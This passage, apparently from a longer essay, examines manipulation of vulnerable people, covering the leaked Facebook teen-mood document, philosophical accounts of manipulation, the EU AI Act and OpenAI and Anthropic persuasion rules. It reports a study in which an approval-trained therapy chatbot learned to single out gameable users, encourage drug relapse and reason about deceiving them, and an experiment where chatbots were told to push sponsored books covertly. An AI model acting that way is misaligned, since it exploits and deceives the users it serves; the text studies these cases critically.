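In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document about young people's moods. SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017) describes the document as 23 pages long and says Facebook confirmed it was real. The document reportedly explained how advertisers could reach users as young as 14 at "moments when young people need a confidence boost". Facebook could reportedly monitor their posts, pictures and other activity to tell when they felt stressed, useless or like a failure. According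 to SFist (2017), two Australian executives wrote the document, apparently for a pitch to a major bank. *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (Cabulea, 2017) reports that it drew on data from more than six million young people.

Facebook called the report misleading. IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals* quotes the company's statement that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotion. According to the statement, a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and the analysis "was never used to target ads". Facebook also said that the data was anonymous and that the research seemed to have skipped the company's review process.

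In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, contradicted this before a US Senate subcommittee. She testified that the company had identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared that information with advertisers. She also said it could detect that a girl had deleted a selfie, which might be a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta, as the company is now called, said her testimony was false. She had been in a position to know, but she had lost her job there in 2017 and had just published a hostile memoir. Her testimony makes the earlier denial harder to accept, but it does not prove that any particular advertiser used the information.

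Even if Facebook only had anonymous data, advertisers could still use it to target vulnerable teenagers. An advertiser who learns that teenagers tend to feel worst on a certain evening can buy ads for that evening without knowing which of them feel bad. He is then choosing when to approach them instead of whom to approach, but still because they are probably easier to persuade when they feel bad.

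Detecting distress is not wrong in itself. A counselling service could use the same information to reach the same teenagers, who may be both in need and vulnerable, like the homeowners on Shapero's list. But the bank's reason for wanting to know about their insecurity looks bad. In this case people planned to exploit weakness, though it is disputed whether anyone carried out the plan. In the therapy experiment, the model exploited weakness without anyone having planned it.

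### Three accounts of manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) discuss the Facebook document as an example of what worries them. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. They see nothing manipulative in a doctor's contact details on a health website, but they would condemn a psychiatrist who advertised to people he suspected of being depressed, when he thought they felt worst.

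This directly explains why it is worse to target the weak. The psychiatrist's advertisement may be true and identical to the doctor's, but the psychiatrist picks his audience and timing so that people will be less able to judge it.

The requirement that the influence be hidden is harder to defend. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, and Adams openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of drunkenness. After a stressful event she gives in. Adams has clearly manipulated her, though he hid nothing. Susser and colleagues think that people who know about an influence can take it into account in their decisions. That may be true of someone reading an advertisement, but knowing what Adams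 is doing does not remove Wilson's craving. His behaviour is wrong because he exploits her, and hiding what he was doing would only have made that easier.

Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. That seems to make the target responsible for preventing it, and a user who depends on a therapy chatbot is poorly placed to do that.

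On Klenk's own account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons for doing so. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness". He now calls it "indifference" because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, the earlier word suggested lazy people, and many manipulators plan carefully. Adams cares only whether Wilson drinks, not whether she has a good reason to.

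The therapy model's training favoured replies that won approval, whoever the user was. Independent users received good reasons because they happened to reward them. If, as this account holds, the model manipulated the gameable users by being indifferent to their reasons, it was just as indifferent to everyone else's. I think that is correct, and it should worry users who consider themselves hard to fool. But the indifference was the same for everyone, so it cannot alone explain why the gameable users have the stronger complaint.

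Robert Noggle defends a third view, which he calls the Mistake Account, in a 2025 book and in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief, a faulty emotion or an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own better judgement. This account fits the therapy experiment well, because a user who is trying not to take drugs, but takes them after the chatbot encourages her, has probably made an akratic choice.

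On Noggle's account, manipulation is bad because the mistakes it causes are bad, so targeting vulnerable people is worse when it leads to more mistakes or more serious ones. But suppose one advertiser sends a misleading offer to people at random, another sends it only to insecure teenagers, and each fools one person and harms them equally. The second advertiser has also treated a teenager's insecurity as an opportunity. Noggle can object that this is disrespectful, but that objection is not based on the mistake.

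Susser and colleagues therefore give the best explanation of why it is worse to target the weak, provided we drop the requirement that manipulation be secret. We can drop it if we follow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who treats manipulation as a matter of degree. In his account, secrecy and exploiting someone's vulnerabilities are two of several features that make an influence a clearer case of manipulation, so Adams can be a manipulator without being secretive.

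### Manipulation that nobody intended

The best explanation of the Facebook case is the hardest to apply to the therapy model. Susser and colleagues require an intention, and nobody intended the model to exploit anyone. Klenk requires an aim to influence, though not to mislead or exploit, and one could say that a model trained to win approval has such an aim in a loose sense. Noggle's account, as the encyclopedia states it, concerns how the influence works, so software could satisfy it without intending anything. But in 1996 Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, which again suggests an intention.

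Williams and colleagues let a model trained on a mix of users, 10 per cent of them gameable, write out its reasoning before replying. This reasoning almost never led it to reject a harmful reply. It usually wrote that the reply would be good for the user, and quite often it proposed to manipulate or deceive her for her own benefit. In a person, this would be strong evidence of a paternalistic intention, much like that of Claire's father. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually produces its reply, and the researchers suggest that training had taught it to justify whatever earned approval.

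Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, avoids the problem of machine intentions by starting with the victim. On this account, someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and technology can be part of such an injustice whether or not it has intentions. A user who relapses because of a chatbot's encouragement can then say she was manipulated without needing a theory of machine minds. But she must still say what the injustice was, which brings back the question of why exploiting her weakness is unjust.

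The encyclopedia also mentions the possibility of tracing the manipulation to a designer who did not take enough care to prevent it. This seems the most useful answer for the therapy model. A developer in 2020 might have said that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour, but a company can't say that after the Williams experiment and the GPT-4o update. If it trains on users' approval and never checks what its model tells the most dependent users, it exposes them to a risk that it could have looked for, even though it doesn't despise them as Adams may despise Wilson.

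### Benn and Lazar on power

*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) is about the use of AI to gather people's data and target them with advertisements, recommendations and other attempts to change their behaviour. Benn and Lazar think critics of this practice pay too much attention to what a persuader does to each person. They allow that selling depressed people products chosen to suit their depression may be unacceptably manipulative, but treat it as an extreme case. In their view, most targeted advertisements are unlikely to change what any given person does, and little is at stake for her if they do.

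They argue that a low chance of success makes the wrong to each person less serious. Suppose someone tries a trick on 25 people, with a small chance of fooling each, and fools one. The other 24 have only weak complaints. A successful attempt is not much worse than a failed one with the same odds, so the person who was fooled has a weaker complaint than someone the trickster was almost certain to fool.

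Benn and Lazar see the greater problem as "stochastic manipulation", in which small effects on individuals add up to a large effect on a population. It gives a few companies the power to shift a whole society's behaviour by a percentage point or two, though nobody has authorised them to do so. Only the companies know how well their methods work. Benn and Lazar compare this to a water supply with a contaminant that may put people under someone else's control, where only one private firm can test the water and it keeps the results secret. Citizens who suspect that others are being manipulated also stop trusting them, even if the suspicion is mostly wrong.

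The argument about odds fails for the therapy model because it assumes that the persuader does not know who will fall for the trick. In training, the model had learned to identify the users on whom encouragement worked, so the chance of harm was low on average across all users but high for each of these. They also risked much more than an unnecessary purchase. Each of them therefore has a serious complaint of her own, whatever we think about the power of technology companies.

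Benn and Lazar are right, though, that she can do little about it alone. They point out that a company may be able to make sensitive predictions about everyone after studying the data of only a fifth of its users, so one person gains almost no privacy by withholding hers. Similarly, she can receive harmful replies even if she never rates any, because the model has learned from other people who write as she does. Only the company has the conversations that might reveal the problem.

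They admit that they have no attractive remedy for the problem they diagnose. An authority strong enough to control these companies would itself need great power, and they think giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even worse.

### What the European ban covers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

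Because of the words "or effect", a company cannot escape the ban by showing that it only wanted satisfied users. In guidelines published the same month, the European Commission acknowledged that a system may learn to manipulate people even if its developer did not intend it, for example by gaming the human feedback in its training.

The list of vulnerabilities is short, however. It covers a teenager because of her age, and someone with a long-term mental illness may count as disabled. A healthy adult who is gullible, or who has come to depend on a chatbot, does not obviously fit. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it, and Walter's grief would probably be excluded for the same reason. Another part of Article 5 bans subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the victim is, and might protect such people. But a lawyer would have to show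 that the chatbot used one of these techniques, when the main complaint is that it chose someone who could not resist ordinary persuasion.

The requirement of significant harm excludes more cases. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome, but they think undermining someone's reasoning harms her even if the attempt to manipulate her fails. Encouraging a user to take drugs would probably meet the requirement, while showing an insecure fourteen-year-old an advertisement for a bank account probably would not. Another European law, the Digital Services Act, does forbid online platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling. The stochastic manipulation that worries Benn and Lazar could also fall outside the vulnerability ban, since it may do very little harm to any one person.

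One reason to keep the ban narrow is that a law against influencing anyone who is easily influenced would cover a great deal of ordinary advertising. Another is that officials would have to decide who is too weak to be spoken to, which Judge Pettiti thought dangerous when Greece did it to protect the cantor's wife. But a regulator has to find the harmed users before enforcing even the narrow ban. An average score will not reveal them, so the regulator would need to compare the chatbot's replies to people who seem dependent on it with its replies to everyone else.

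## AI company rules on persuading chosen people

A company that runs a chatbot can refuse to help with some kinds of persuasion long before a regulator gets involved. But it usually sees only the message a user wants written, not the list of people who will get it. OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with this problem differently, and both have revised their rules since 2025.

### OpenAI's ban on targeting

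OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version forbids them to produce content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". Customers cannot override this ban. The models may still write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, such as a speech explaining why a candidate is the best choice.

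OpenAI's rule is broader than the word "manipulate" suggests, since it treats political persuasion as manipulation largely because of who receives it. It forbids, for example, asking for a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, even though such a letter could consist entirely of honest argument. OpenAI says it restricts messages for specific audiences as a precaution while its models become more persuasive.

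OpenAI's rule against tailored persuasion applies even when the listener has asked to be persuaded. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him general arguments for the other side and information relevant to his interests, but not tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI reasons that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Because tailoring adds so little to a chatbot's effect, the refusal deprives the father of little and protects other people only slightly.

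OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this rule in the December 2025 or August 2026 update, though both included small edits that the notes don't itemise.

OpenAI's separate *Usage policies* (2026) apply to people who use its services. The version in force since 20 November bans political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization". It also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities and profiling them by their personal traits. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users may get help with a speech that a person will deliver, but they may not produce separate messages for different groups of voters, even if someone reviews each one, or use the software to assess which voter should receive which message.

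That last ban applies directly to audience selection, regardless of the message or how the audience is chosen. OpenAI says the limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. It doesn't claim that all such selection is wrong.

### Anthropic's move towards honesty rules

Anthropic once forbade people to use its model, Claude, to advocate for any candidate, party, issue or position, or to contact officials to influence legislation. This ruled out using Claude for almost any political persuasion. In 2025 Anthropic dropped this blanket ban after users said it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It instead banned deceptive uses and "voter and campaign targeting".

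The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Its standards for all users no longer include a general ban on targeting voters. They forbid misleading voters, hiding who sponsored a message meant to influence the public or officials, and sending voters mass automated messages that conceal their artificial origin. They also forbid abusive practices that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, a rule worded much like one in the European AI Act.

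Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, adds a different check, which is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This works well for Walter, because a persuader who had to tell him "I chose you because you can't refuse" would probably give up. It works less well for Ellen, because Nora could comfortably tell her why she had written, and the school parents would still know nothing about it. The check also concerns Claude's own influence on the person it is talking to, but when a user asks for a letter to send to somebody else, the user does the persuading.

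### Four requests from a tenants' group

Suppose Rosa runs a tenants' group that wants the state to pay for a lawyer for anyone facing eviction. The proposal is on the ballot, and the legislature could also pass it. Rosa asks a chatbot to write an opinion article for the local newspaper, a leaflet for tenants facing eviction, messages for undecided voters of one ethnic group, and a letter to a legislator she names. She could use the same argument in all four.

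The newspaper article is the easiest to judge. It addresses a general audience, and landlords can read it and reply. OpenAI doesn't say how many readers make a message "scaled", but an article that one person signs and submits is presumably acceptable. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists creating campaign content among the legitimate requests Claude should help with.

Whether OpenAI's rules allow the leaflet depends on what it says. Rosa can explain how to respond to an eviction notice and where to find free advice, because none of that is political. If she adds "Vote yes" and prints five hundred copies, she is probably distributing campaign messages to a chosen group. Yet these tenants have more at stake in the vote than almost anyone, and Rosa picked them because they need the information. OpenAI's rules seem to forbid ordinary advocacy in this case. Anthropic's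 would allow either version if it was accurate and didn't hide who was behind it.

A lender could use the same list of tenants to sell ruinous loans. Anthropic's policy explicitly forbids predatory lending, and OpenAI's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities should cover it too. Both companies can therefore distinguish Rosa from the lender, even though she and the lender chose the same people. Anthropic also has a rule that applies to well-meaning helpers. If Rosa used Claude to advise tenants on their individual cases, a qualified person would have to review the advice first, and the tenants would have to be told that AI had produced it.

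The companies differ most on the messages for one ethnic group. OpenAI clearly forbids them, even if every statement is true and the group suffers unusually many evictions. Anthropic's general standards would let Rosa send them, provided she was honest about their content and source. That seems right for Rosa, but the same standards would also allow some worse uses. They forbid discouraging people from voting only when it is done "through deception or intimidation", so a campaign could send Black voters the genuine video of Hillary Clinton in the hope that they would stay at home. OpenAI's ban on demobilization isn't limited to those methods.

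Anthropic's ban on misleading voters might cover Mitchell's candidate, Peter, but a reviewer could tell only by comparing what different voters had received from him.

The letter to the legislator is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's rules. The Model Spec's ban covers persuasion aimed at "specific individuals", and the usage policies forbid lobbying but don't specify whether one citizen's letter counts as lobbying. Taken literally, these rules could stop Rosa from using ChatGPT to petition her own representative, whose job includes hearing from her. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, and a clear exception for signed letters to officials would fix it. Anthropic permits the letter if Rosa doesn't conceal who is paying for it.

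Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires Rosa to tell the landlords that she has written. Anthropic's policy also doesn't stop her from asking Claude which of twenty committee members would be easiest to win over, if she then writes to that member honestly. OpenAI's ban on lobbying probably does, but it would also stop her from asking which member was responsible for housing.

### What a company can check

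Rosa can avoid many of these rules by not mentioning her audience. If a chatbot writes her a general article, it can't stop her from mailing copies only to voters of one ethnic group. Nora could also get her letter about lead pipes written without mentioning Walter, then mail it to him.

The company can see the selection only when a user asks the software to make it, for example by uploading a list of residents and asking who has recently lost a spouse. OpenAI's ban on choosing recipients is therefore more useful than its ban on writing for a particular group. Software makes it much easier to search a long list for people who are unlikely to resist, whereas anyone can adapt a letter without it. But a ban that also covers finding the tenants who most need a lawyer is too broad. A better rule would forbid selecting people for their vulnerability and require users to record their criteria for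 any other selection.

Writing a rule doesn't guarantee that models follow it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) introduced an automated way to check models against their makers' published guidelines and noted that nobody had checked this systematically before. In 2026, Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent. In longer simulated conversations, where someone tried to build an influence operation step by step, the figures were 94 and 90 per cent. These are good results, but a test of whether a model follows a policy can't detect harmful choices of whom to persuade if the policy permits them.

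OpenAI's rules on use also matter more than they once did. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the framework it uses to assess new models.

### Advertisements inside a conversation

A chatbot company that sells advertising must choose which users see the ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for American users on its free plan and a paid plan called Go, according to LeoDex's *OpenAI bans political ads as ChatGPT begins ad testing in US*.

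An advertiser can infer from a search for "washing machine" that someone may want to buy one. In a conversation with a chatbot, that person might add that her old machine flooded the kitchen this morning, that she has three children and that she can't face comparing models. The flood shows that she needs a washing machine, and her reluctance to compare models shows that she will probably accept whatever the chatbot suggests.

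OpenAI said in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, that it continued to prohibit political advertisements on its platform. Its reason was consistency with its ban on mass campaign messages.

OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services to promote unhealthy dieting or age-restricted goods to minors, or to stigmatise their bodies. Since December 2025, the Model Spec has also included separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. A shop that built a chatbot on OpenAI's models could not use it to sell diet pills to a fourteen-year-old girl. Make-up itself is harmless, so whether the chatbot could suggest it just after she said she felt ugly depends on the general ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The usage policies govern what customers do, so they don't settle how OpenAI itself matches advertisements to its users' conversations.

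### Testing the "Sponsored" label

The usual remedy for hidden advertising is a label. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested one on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote.

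Some participants used an ordinary search page with the promoted books at the top. Others talked to one of five leading AI models. In one chatbot condition, the promoted books came first but the model described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the promoted books. In one of these, participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. In another, the researchers also told the model to hide what it was doing.

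| How the books were promoted | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed first in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed first by a neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. A book chosen at random had about a 20 per cent chance of being a promoted one.

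Persuasion therefore had a much larger effect than placement, which made little difference. The warning and labels together lowered the figure by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the true effect could be anything from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase, so labels may still be useful. The researchers also tested the unlabelled group in January and the labelled group in February, rather than in a single experiment. But even a 12-point reduction would have left about half the participants choosing a promoted book.

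The low detection score in the labelled group is harder to interpret. Someone who saw "Sponsored" may have said she noticed no bias because the chatbot had been open about it. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice.

A label would do so little partly because of how the models persuaded people. They praised the promoted books, but conversations were most likely to end in a promoted choice when the model attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. A reader can't tell from a label on one book that the chatbot has described the others unfairly, so, like Peter's voters, she can't correct for information she doesn't know is missing.

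Concealment made the models less persuasive because it involved toning down their sales talk. A law that banned only concealment could therefore expose customers to more persuasion, though they would have a chance of recognising it.

The participants may not have minded much. When offered a dollar in exchange for their book, people the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. Only about a third had kept it before that, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that they learned something important from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

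A warning also did little to make DebunkBot less persuasive, though that chatbot was offering accurate evidence and had nothing to sell. The listener is still entitled to know whose interests a chatbot is serving, but disclosure can't be relied on to protect her. Salvi and colleagues propose separating recommendations from advertising, auditing the instructions companies give their models, and restricting the techniques that shopping chatbots may use. The weak effect of placement supports the first proposal, because an advertisement beside an honest answer would probably sway shoppers much less than a chatbot with a product to sell.

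The researchers assigned both the promoted books and the participants at random, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an advertiser chooses vulnerable customers. A seller who approached only people too tired to compare products might do even better, and a label would probably help those people least.

### How people judge AI outreach

Disclosing the use of AI may hurt a campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom for *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. Each respondent considered being contacted about a political issue that mattered to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact was meant to inform or persuade, and whether it came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

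In both countries, people judged persuasive outreach less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds than informational outreach. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Responses on all five measures were also more negative when the outreach came from a chatbot instead of a human. The respondents only imagined the contact, so they might have reacted differently to an actual conversation, particularly with a polite and well-informed chatbot.

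Disapproval alone is weak evidence that AI outreach is wrong. The respondents also rated human campaigners lower for trying to persuade them, and a rule based on that reaction would forbid Rosa to knock on doors. Their objection to the chatbot is stronger because, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out, a human campaigner can at least in principle be held to account for what she says, and her effort may show that she believes it. Users of r/changemyview had a similar complaint when they found they had been arguing with software.

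The results also give campaigns a reason to hide that they are using AI and that they are trying to persuade people. A campaign that honestly labels its chatbot will lose some goodwill that a dishonest campaign would keep for as long as nobody finds out. Anthropic's bans on hidden sponsors and on bots that pass as human are therefore worth enforcing even if labels change few minds, because without enforcement honest campaigns are at a disadvantage.
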